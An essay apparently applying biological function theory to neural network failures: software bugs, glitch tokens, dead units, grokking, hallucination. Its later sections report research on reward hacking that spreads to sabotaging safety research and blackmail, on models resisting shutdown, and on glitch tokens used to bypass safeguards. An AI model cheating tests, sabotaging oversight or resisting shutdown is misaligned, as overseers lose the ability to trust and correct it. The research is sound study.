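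A fault outside the network can still disturb what happens inside it. Each token the software chooses becomes part of the input for the next one, so after a wrong choice every component processes text that the model would rarely have written. *A domino theory of disease* argues that diseases are dysfunctions that cause dysfunctions or mismatches in other traits. It uses the term "somatic mismatch" for the equivalent in the body, where a trait is mismatched with the body's own internal environment.

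A later fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows this more clearly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains that the tool normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it made each change. To save time, engineers decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and the company took over a week to find the cause after users complained.

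Two other changes made Claude Code worse, though neither was a bug. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and had told the model to keep its messages short, which made its score on one test drop by 3%. Both changes worked as designed, and the company reversed them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a commentary on the post, Willison (2026) accepted that the models were not to blame. But Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

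The table lists what falls short in each case by the four standards.

| Case | Objective as computed | Effect that led training to keep the part | Developer's intention | Task in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward sign | Nothing, since explicit text scored well | Nothing | The reward code and the resulting model | The model, for anyone who wants a cheerful story |
| GPT-4o update | Nothing, if flattering answers scored highest | Nothing, if training kept the parts for pleasing users | The weighting of the signals and the resulting model | The model, for a user who wants a candid opinion |
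| Goblins | Nothing, where the Nerdy reward applied | Nothing, if training kept the parts for playfulness or for the words | The Nerdy reward signal and the resulting model | The model, for a user who finds the habit annoying |
| Bugs in the software around Claude | The answer, if a training program had scored it | No part of the model | The routing, server settings, token search or reasoning cache | The answer |

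### Moths without lichen

Biologists know many cases of sound traits that fail in the wrong surroundings. Cofnas defines evolutionary mismatch as a change in the environment that makes traits worse at producing the effects selection favoured, or stops them from producing those effects at all. For example, pale wings hid peppered moths on lichen-covered trees until factory smoke killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark. The wings still grew as before, but they no longer hid the moths.

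Claude's components were in much the same position when the software lost their best token or their earlier reasoning, except that engineers could fix the software.

The comparison fits the GPT-4o update poorly. Its flattering answers still pleased many users, so the parts that produced them were still having the effect that training had apparently favoured. Cofnas points out that mice living without cats cannot use their mechanisms for escaping cats and are better off. In GPT-4o, the parts performed their function, but users were worse off. Garson's example of an antibody that attacks healthy tissue is a closer match.

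The goblins resemble what Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, calls a developmental mismatch, in which an animal or a child acquires strategies that suit its early environment and then has to live in a very different one. Garson argues that some mental disorders may arise this way without any dysfunction, which contradicts Jerome Wakefield's view that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. *What are Mental Disorders?* discusses a similar argument that ADHD involves a broad, exploring kind of attention that was once useful and causes trouble only in modern classrooms. Wakefield can reply that, if so, it is a mistake to call ADHD a disorder. Someone could say the same of the goblins, which suited the Nerdy personality and were out of place elsewhere.

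### Unwanted or illegitimate

On selected-effect theories, traits can get their functions from natural selection, which has no intentions. So on these theories, the fact that nobody meant to train the model on the reversed reward is little reason to deny that it has a genuine function of writing explicit text.

Suppose two teams run identical code with the sign reversed, one by accident and the other to produce bad text for testing a filter. With the same data and random numbers, they get the same weights by the same steps. If a mistake could cancel a function, the accidental model's parts would lack a function that the deliberate model's parts have, even though training shaped both in exactly the same way. The models differ only in whether they do what their developers intended. Parts of both have the function of writing explicit text, whether or not the developers wanted it.

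Millikan's derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it, complicate this. The function of the first team's program was to produce cheerful text, so the parts it made may have inherited that function and be failing at it, while performing the function they got from their own history of reward. Whether they inherited it depends on whether the program made them in roughly the normal way. A reversed sign may change only one character of the code, but it inverts what the program does, and Millikan's condition does not specify whether to judge closeness to normal by the code or by what the program does.

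If the derived function does count, the accidental model's parts are malfunctioning after all, by the standard of the program's designers. The GPT-4o update is an even harder case. OpenAI built its training program to reward answers that users liked and also to produce a model that follows its published principles, which discourage sycophancy. A part that makes answers more flattering would then perform one derived function and fail at another, and we can't decide which should take priority by pointing to a bug in the code, because there isn't one.

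## Parts with no history of use

Training shaped the parts that wrote explicit text or flattered users, even though nobody wanted the result. Other parts of a network never did anything that training could reward, or stopped being useful before training ended. Selected-effect theories base a part's function on its history, so it is less clear how they apply to these parts.

### Swampman's heart

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home and writes philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Ruth Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. Davidson was interested in the double's lack of a personal past, since Swampman has never met the friends he seems to recognise, while Millikan was interested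 in his lack of ancestors.

Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did. But no earlier heart's pumping helped to produce it, so on selected-effect theories pumping is not its function, and its failure would not be a malfunction. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, accepts this and holds that his organs function properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests. On her view, if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

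Her argument depends on why we can learn about one thing by studying another. We can learn about Davidson's heart from other people's because humans inherit copies of genes from a common stock, and selection keeps removing harmful changes. We can also learn about it from Swampman's because the two are physically identical. But these two reasons do not combine to justify inferences between Swampman and the rest of us. Lightning could just as well have made something slightly different from Davidson, or something slightly different from that, and so on to a starfish or the Eiffel Tower. No natural boundary in this series separates the things that ought to have a working heart from the rest.

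A doctor would still treat Swampman if his heart grew weak, and she could reasonably use Davidson's medical records. Millikan's view allows this, since the physical likeness makes the records informative. But the view also implies that the heart is diseased only relative to the doctor's interest in keeping him alive, which is harder to accept.

*Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) reports that Millikan, Neander and Papineau have dismissed Swampman as fictitious and so irrelevant to a theory about real organisms. Peters thinks this reply fails. *Functions and mental representation* replaces the lightning that creates Swampman with genetic engineering, and describes how people could, with current knowledge, produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the required sense. It concludes that a theory of representation should not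 use a historical notion of function.

The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests a compromise that distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things whose structure merely looks optimised, meaning that we can predict many of their features by assuming they serve the usual purposes well. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. According to the post, there is a reasonable case for each notion.

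Neural networks with no history actually exist, because developers create one whenever they fill a network with random weights. In the discussion of *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the post's author doubts that such a network would contain a unit that reliably detects dogs, but finds it plausible that some units would detect edges. Like Swampman's heart, these edge detectors would do something useful by chance.

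Training can give a part a function without changing it. One commenter cites an experiment in which researchers left the random weights of an image classifier unchanged and chose only which ones to keep. The resulting network reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On Garson's theory, the weights they kept could have functions, because the researchers chose them over others for what they contributed.

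### Glitch tokens

Before training a language model, developers fix its vocabulary, the list of tokens into which a program called a tokenizer splits text. They usually build the list from a separate, smaller collection of text by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together. If a string is common in that collection but rare in the model's training text, the vocabulary will contain a token that hardly ever appears in training.

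Rumbelow and Watkins published the best-known examples in 2023. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* explains that they were grouping GPT-2's tokens by similarity when they noticed some strange ones close to the average of all 50,257. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When prompts contained such tokens, GPT-3 models gave evasive or bizarre answers, and sometimes insulted Watkins. The models also gave different answers to the same prompt at settings that should always give the same one, but commenters noted that this happened with ordinary prompts too.

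Commenters on the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Their usernames probably appeared often enough in the tokenizer's data to become tokens, and then nearly vanished from the training data when developers filtered out comments without real text.

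Land and Bartolo (2024) searched systematically for under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They ranked each model's vocabulary by signs of under-training in the weights, then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that should make a model repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. In most models, they confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

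The counts depend on how closely the tokenizer's training data matches the model's. Each model in this table uses one of two vocabularies, and Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 tokens in each model.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from its training data | 10 |
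| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed case in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The string is the same in all three vocabularies, and only its training history differs.

More recent figures look much higher. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one test, and between about 7% and 10% failed repetition alone. But any difference between the token and the model's answer counted as a failed repetition, so many of these are probably ordinary tokens that the model handles slightly inaccurately. The paper also cites user reports of similar trouble in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

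### The input side and the output side

A language model stores two lists of numbers for each token. The input vector represents the token when it appears in the text. The output vector determines how likely the model is to produce it. Suppose that the network has turned the text so far into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. The score of token j is then

score of j = output vector of j · h

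where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If p_j is the probability that the model gives token j, the gradient of the usual loss for its output vector is

(p_j − 1) × h if j is the token that came next

p_j × h otherwise

Training therefore changes the output vector of every token at every step, even if the token never occurs. Suppose h is (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.1 and a token that never occurs has a probability of 0.001. The gradient is (0.002, 0.001), so the vector moves by (−0.0002, −0.0001), and the token's score for the same h falls by 0.0005. The change gets smaller as p_j falls, but it always lowers the score. If the token that came next had a probability of 0.6, its score rises by 0.2. Training raises an ordinary token's score at some steps and lowers it at others, but it only lowers the score of a token that never occurs. Land and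 Bartolo note that the output vectors of such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction, which may let the model give them all very low scores at once.

The model uses the input vector only when the token is in the text, so if the token never appears in training, the vector's gradient is always zero. If the developers apply weight decay to all the input vectors, this one shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it stays at its random starting value. A commenter on the 2023 post describes an exchange in which ChatGPT was asked about a rare three-character string and then asked to repeat the question. It answered "What is?", as though the string had not been there.

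Some models, including GPT-2, save memory by using the same vector for a token as input and as output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that, in models with separate vectors, the output vectors change much more than the input vectors, especially early in training. It suggests that the output side therefore dominates when the two share a vector. If a token never appears in training, its shared vector is trained only from the output side, but the model still uses that vector when the token later appears as input.

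The output vector plausibly has a function. On Shea's account, feedback stabilised it because the low score it gave the token kept reducing the loss, and its function is to keep the token improbable. When a user asks the model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the model can't, the output vector is doing what training shaped it to do. The request is outside the vector's Normal conditions, because the token was never the right answer in training.

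The input vector of a token that never appeared in training did not affect the loss, so on a selected-effect theory it has no function and cannot malfunction. Unlike Swampman's heart, it is not useful by chance either. The later layers that receive it may all be working properly, since training never prepared them for such a vector.

On Millikan's account of derived functions, the input vector for a token that never occurred in training still has no derived function. The vocabulary specifies exactly which string the vector stands for, whereas an attention head could derive only the vague function of helping to predict the data. But a derived function also requires the training program to have made the vector in roughly the way it usually makes successful ones, by adjusting them on text in which their tokens occur. If a token occurred a few times, its vector was briefly adjusted in this way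 and might count as a badly made representation of its string.

Later training often leaves the problem in place. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that a base model's odd responses to these tokens carry over to the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The responses were similar enough to identify the base models behind several of OpenAI's fine-tuned models.

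Tang and colleagues tested a repair that doesn't change any weights. Their program replaces a glitch token with better-trained tokens that spell the same string. This fixed 85% of the failures on average. In one example, a model mistook "fortawesome", an icon library, for a game about building forts until the program split the word differently. The repair's success suggests that the rest of the network can usually handle these strings if it receives them in a familiar form.

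Deleting a glitch token from the tokenizer's merging rules works less well, because the tokenizer may use that token to build a longer one. For example, it builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model began to fail on a word it had handled correctly. The vocabulary entry is therefore useful in tokenization, although the model does badly when it receives the token.

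### Dead units

A dead unit is one that never activates. Suppose a unit multiplies its input, which ranges from 0 to 3, by a weight of 1, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative total with zero. It is active whenever its input exceeds 1. If an unusually large update makes it subtract 4 instead, the total is never positive. A slight change to the weight or the amount subtracted would still leave the output at zero, so the gradient for both is zero and training no longer corrects them. The unit recovers only if earlier layers change enough to send it larger inputs.

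Units can fall silent for different reasons, and on a selected-effect theory the reason matters.

A unit may be silent from the start because of its random weights. Such a unit has never contributed anything, so it has no function. It also fails Sullivan-Bissett's condition that a part must descend from one that worked.

A bad update may silence a useful unit, as in the example. If the unit's activity was still lowering the loss just before the update, the unit had a function that it can no longer perform. This is the clearest case of malfunction among the parts discussed here.

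Training may also silence a unit gradually because its activity raises the loss. Each time the unit is active, the gradient pushes its total input down, until it is never active again. This unit is not failing at anything, but it doesn't have the function of being silent either, at least not in the way that a glitch token's output vector has the function of keeping the token's score low. That is because the vector lowers the score at every step, while a dead unit has no effect that training could keep favouring.

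Checkpoints can help distinguish the last two cases. Researchers could take the checkpoint just after the unit fell silent, restore the unit's earlier weights and measure the loss on the training data. If the loss falls, the silence was probably damage, but if it rises, training silenced the unit because doing so lowered the loss. A much later checkpoint would be less informative, because other units may have taken over the unit's role. If no checkpoints survive, the forum post's structural notion may help, since a unit silenced by one bad number may still have weights that pick out a recognisable pattern.

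Dead units can be very common. In 2023 Elena Voita and colleagues ran the OPT family of language models on a large, varied collection of text. In some early layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion weights, more than 70% of the units never activated. Most of these units probably stopped activating during training, because a unit with random weights has about an even chance of activating on a given input. It is unclear from this figure whether bad updates or the loss caused them to stop.

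Some units that seem dead may activate only rarely. If a unit is active on one token in 100 million, there is about a 90% chance that it will not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many newer models use a smoother activation rule that rarely gives exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a unit counts as inactive.

Units in sparse autoencoders can also die, meaning that they stop activating. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of an autoencoder's units could die without preventive measures. When they initialized the weights differently and added a loss that trained dead units to reduce the remaining reconstruction error, only 7% of the units in a 16-million-unit autoencoder were dead.

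Pruning a unit that gives zero on every input makes the model smaller without changing its outputs, no matter why the unit is dead. The reason matters more if training will continue. In 2023 Ghada Sokar and colleagues studied agents learning to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, and found that the share of nearly inactive units grew during training. Pruning these units did not hurt the agents' scores, but networks with many of them were worse at learning something new. Sokar and colleagues therefore periodically gave such units new random input weights and set their output weights to zero, so that the reset did not immediately change the network's outputs, and the agents learned better.

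A reset unit starts again without a history. Resetting makes sense for a unit that was never useful or was deliberately silenced during training, but it discards whatever a damaged unit had learned. Restoring a damaged unit from an earlier checkpoint might be better if the rest of the network has not changed too much.

### Vestiges and grokking

A vestige is a part that was once used but no longer is. By Griffiths's test for the ostrich's wing, such a part loses its function once enough time has passed that a useless part would have begun to shrink. Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly proposed in 1994 that a part's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently.

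A small network that learned modular addition is a good test because researchers have followed its parts throughout training. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers, with sums wrapping around at 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right and the others wrong, then much later became good at the others too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

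Nanda and colleagues showed that the network first memorised the training sums and later built a general method based on a few wave frequencies. They measured memorisation by removing those frequencies from the network's output, and the general method by keeping only those frequencies. Memorisation took about 1,400 steps. During the next 8,000, the circuit for the general method grew while the network relied less and less on memorisation. The memorising components then shrank away over roughly 4,600 more steps, and the network's answers to the unseen sums improved sharply only in this last stage.

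In the last stage, the memorising components are vestiges. It is harder to say whether they still have a function in the long middle stage, when the general circuit is growing alongside them.

Weight decay lets us express Griffiths's period in training steps. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so a weight that the loss gradient does not maintain shrinks by 0.1% at each step. It loses a tenth of its size in about 105 steps and half in about 690. A useless part will therefore have begun to shrink within a few hundred steps.

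After 8,000 steps without support from the loss, a weight would keep only about 0.03% of its original size. But the memorising components were still large enough at the end of the middle stage to spoil the answers to unseen sums, so the loss must have supported them for much of that time, presumably because they helped with the training sums. By Griffiths's and Godfrey-Smith's standards, they still had the function of recalling training answers for at least part of the middle stage, even though the general circuit was beginning to make them unnecessary. They were not malfunctioning when they spoiled the answer to an unseen sum, because recalling stored answers had only ever helped with the training sums.

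The two standards can give different answers for a network trained without weight decay. Suppose a general circuit there reduces the training error to zero while the memorising components stay as they are. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the memorising components lose their function, because nothing they do explains why they are still there. On a literal reading of Griffiths's, they may keep it indefinitely, because useless parts in this network do not dwindle. Godfrey-Smith's answer seems better. A part that persists only because nothing removes it is like a rock on a beach, and it seems odd that turning off weight decay would prolong its function.

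Developers can also stop training partway through the clean-up. The network's weights then stay fixed, so it keeps its remaining vestiges, and "recent selection" can only mean selection in the last stretch of training.

### Whether these parts are simply defective

An engineer might think these distinctions don't matter. A car is defective if the factory never connected its airbag, even though that airbag has never worked. It would be strange to call an airbag broken only if it had once worked.

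The engineer can also point to the harm that glitch tokens cause. Land and Bartolo note that these tokens waste space in the vocabulary, can break software that relies on the model and may help people get around its safeguards. When Tang and colleagues inserted such tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. An engineer would still want to fix the input vectors responsible after learning that they had no function.

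This argument is strong for input vectors. Developers assign each one the job of representing a particular string, just as the car's designers assign a job to the airbag. By that standard, a glitch token's input vector is malfunctioning, because it fails on an ordinary request due to its own state. Selected-effect theorists can accept this, as long as they add that the standard comes from the design and not from what training selected.

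The argument is weaker for output vectors. Developers want a model to be able to repeat any string, but they also want it to give improbable tokens a low probability, and these vectors do that on nearly all text.

The case for malfunction is weaker still for dead units, because developers choose how many units a layer has without assigning a job to each one. A layer with 70% dead units may be a poor use of memory, and the developers may be right to call it badly designed, but it does not follow that each dead unit is defective. Many vocabularies also include reserved tokens, which developers leave unused so that they can give them a meaning in later fine-tuning. These tokens have no history of use either, and they are as their designers want them.

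The developers wanted a network that could add, so by the design standard the memorising components fell short throughout training, both at the beginning, when memorising the answers lowered the loss, and at the end, when it did nothing useful. An engineer deciding whether to train for longer needs to distinguish these stages, and for that she needs to know the components' history.

An engineer choosing a repair also needs to know whether the part ever worked. Restoring an earlier checkpoint could reactivate a unit that one bad update had made inactive, but it would not fix GPT-J's input vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp" if no earlier version of that vector ever worked. In that case, the model needs training on text that contains the token, or a tokenizer that splits the string into tokens the model has already learned.

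## What the verdict changes in diagnosing misalignment

Suppose a language model cites a nonexistent court case to a lawyer. If a part of the model is broken, the developers should look for what damaged it, but if every part is doing what training shaped it to do, they should look at the training.

Damage usually happens by accident in one copy or training run, so another run with the same recipe should rarely have the same fault. The errors should appear wherever the network relies on the damaged part. If training still favours what the part used to do, more of the same training should reduce the errors, and so should restoring the part from an earlier checkpoint.

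If the parts are working as trained, the error should appear in most runs that use the same objective and similar data. It should grow as long as it earns reward or lowers the loss, and spread to similar inputs. Repairing a single part may not last, because further training can rebuild the error elsewhere in the network. For example, emergent misalignment returned after researchers stopped a model from strengthening a fixed set of features.

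These expectations have exceptions. For example, a bug in the training recipe can damage the same part in every run, and an error that improves the training score may stop growing once it can't improve the score any further.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They also asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, and each invented a different one.

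Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no falsehoods. A model cannot work out a birthday from a pattern, so it depends on having seen that birthday often enough. They measure how often this is not so:

singleton rate = facts that appear exactly once ÷ all appearances of such facts

Alan Turing used a similar ratio to estimate how often the next item in a sample will be one that has not appeared before. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts, with high probability, a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least

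singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N

where N is the number of training examples. "Well-calibrated" means here that the answers the model rates as likely appear in the training text about as often as it predicts. Suppose the text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.2, each person has 364 wrong dates, and the bound is about 0.18. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be bad at predicting text, so pre-training doesn't produce it.

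Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points, and guessing would beat abstaining only when the model was more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the instructions of the main tests.

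Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress these. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but responds with an apology when asked about an unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

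The same circuit seems to explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited them, the model eventually declined to answer. It had apparently learned to recognise his name but had not learned about any of his papers.

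This circuit may be sound even though it let through a guess. Fine-tuning trains the assistant not to guess, so the circuit's function may be to let an answer through when the model has learned it, in which case the circuit did not perform its function here. Its function may instead be to let answers through when the name is familiar, which it did. As with the frog, both descriptions could fit the history, since a model has usually learned something about the people whose names it recognises. On either description, the circuit may be undamaged and have let the guess through because familiarity is a poor guide to knowledge in Karpathy's case. The case for damage would be stronger if an earlier checkpoint had declined the question while training still rewarded it for declining.

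The circuit probably developed in two stages. Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders trained on a base model to find directions in its activations that represent whether the model knows about a person or thing. The same directions affected whether the chat version refused to answer, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, refusal is a newer function than recognition, and a recogniser that worked well for predicting text may be too crude for deciding when to refuse.

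The two accounts of hallucination can both be true. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model tends to guess, and Lindsey and colleagues explain how a particular guess occurred despite the circuit that usually prevents guessing. Lindsey and colleagues also trace hallucination to the pre-training objective.

They would conflict only if someone used both to judge the same part by the same standard. If later training penalised wrong guesses, the circuit failed to do what that training favoured when it allowed the Karpathy answer. If later training rewarded lucky guesses, it may have strengthened the tendency of familiar names to suppress "can't answer", and the circuit did what training rewarded. We can't tell which happened from the circuit alone, without knowing how Anthropic scored guesses during training.

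The pattern of errors suggests that hallucination in general comes from training. Models from different companies hallucinate, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to invent information about it. The familiarity circuit also suggests that models should invent information especially often when a name is familiar but the particular fact is rare. Researchers could test this by comparing models' answers to questions about famous people's obscure work with their answers to questions about obscure people.

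Repairing the circuit would also have drawbacks. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the familiarity features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified" instead of basketball. Their account of the circuit is incomplete. They had to change the features by far more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question.

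Some persistent errors fit neither diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as four tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. V3 seems to lack the ability to count the letters, at least when it answers immediately, so neither restoring an earlier checkpoint nor penalising guesses would be enough.

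Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, takes the "working as trained" verdict much further. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Sarma writes that ChatGPT "did not malfunction, nor did it lie", and that the lawyers erred by treating it as a witness. Sarma also argues that hallucination results from optimisation and that no correction to training can remove it.

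The first claim is plausible if the standard is the training objective, though the lawyers' standard was different. The second claim does not follow from it, because developers can change what training rewards, and fine-tuning did teach Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline the question about Batkin. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucination entirely by answering from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know", though such a model would be much less useful.

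### Misalignment from reward hacking

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models whose unwanted behaviour did earn reward. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these were real tasks from Anthropic's production training, and the team also fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents. The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways the tasks had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

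The team found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. A model trained with the last method, called inoculation prompting, still cheats but shows much less of the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both effects in Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat cheated nearly 100% of the time.

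To measure wider misalignment, Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI probed for behaviour such as deception. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained with permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never cheated.

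This is a problem for the idea that training selects only for outputs. The models learned to give the same kinds of answer and earned the same reward with or without permission. If selection acted only on outputs, it favoured the same thing in both cases, and we can't explain why the models behave differently in other situations.

If a defender of the behavioural idea includes the inputs, the two models did behave differently, since one learned to cheat after reading that cheating was allowed and the other learned to cheat without permission. But neither model practised blackmail or framing colleagues in training, so even a complete list of training inputs and outputs would not determine what either would do when it had the chance.

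Different parts or motives likely produced the cheating with and without permission. An obliging assistant will cheat if its instructions permit it, so rewarding the answer need not strengthen anything harmful. Without permission, cheating comes more readily from a tendency to disregard what the user wants, and the reward strengthens that tendency. Emergent misalignment showed something similar when models trained on insecure code became malicious only if the prompts gave no good reason for requesting the code. The behavioural selection model can accommodate this because it allows several motives to fit the same rewarded behaviour. But it then has to include what the network was like before training and how the prompt led it to interpret the behaviour.

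On a selected-effect theory, researchers should assign functions to the parts that produced the rewarded answers rather than infer functions from the answers. If a tendency to disregard the user produced the rewarded cheating, it gained the function of getting programs past the tests. The blackmail would then be a side effect of that tendency, and no part would be malfunctioning.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained openly available models at the UK's AI Security Institute and found no measurable benefit from it. The models trained with a request to cheat had the highest average rate of misalignment. But most rates were low and the uncertainty was large, so they acknowledge that the experiment is weak evidence about inoculation.

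Permission during training may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code, with a prompt that explained the behaviour away, behaved well under ordinary instructions. Telling them "You are evil" still easily brought out misalignment, and telling them that they write insecure code brought it out to some degree. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment, even if the two prompts have opposite meanings. The effect was generally weaker when models trained on their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it did not disappear.

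Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet its stated views were a poor guide to what training would strengthen. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

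The method did work when the documents introduced a new association. Ordinary training on the tasks hardly changed how often the model judged ethical questions by their consequences. But a model that learned to cheat after reading that models which cheat favour such judgements gave them much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that pre-training links cheating with misconduct too firmly for their documents to override, though they tested only one model and a limited amount of text.

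### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In the reward-hacking experiments, researchers knew what had earned the reward. Often, though, they see only the behaviour and have to infer its cause. For example, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. The models may have acquired a drive to survive, or they may have been trying to finish their work.

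In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested these explanations in a similar environment. The user told Gemini 2.5 Pro to request maths problems one at a time and submit the answers at the end. On its third request, the model received a warning that the next request would shut it down. The researchers counted it as complying only if it made that request immediately, and as non-compliant if it looked around the file system first. This is stricter than Palisade's measure of successful sabotage.

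| Version of the task | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| User says in advance that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| User says that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

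A drive to survive should have made the model resist most when shutdown meant its replacement, and resist even after finishing the work, but the model did neither. When it failed to comply with the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning about completing the task or saving its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the last three versions.

Each percentage comes from 1,000 attempts. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so the experiment does not exclude rare resistance. The clarified instructions gave shutdown precedence and also told the model to keep requesting problems. The second instruction was added because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions about how to comply.

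The model also may not have believed that the threat was real. In 33% of its failures under the original instructions, and 89% of the rarer failures after an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Its compliance when threatened with replacement is weaker evidence against a survival drive if it thought the threat was fictional.

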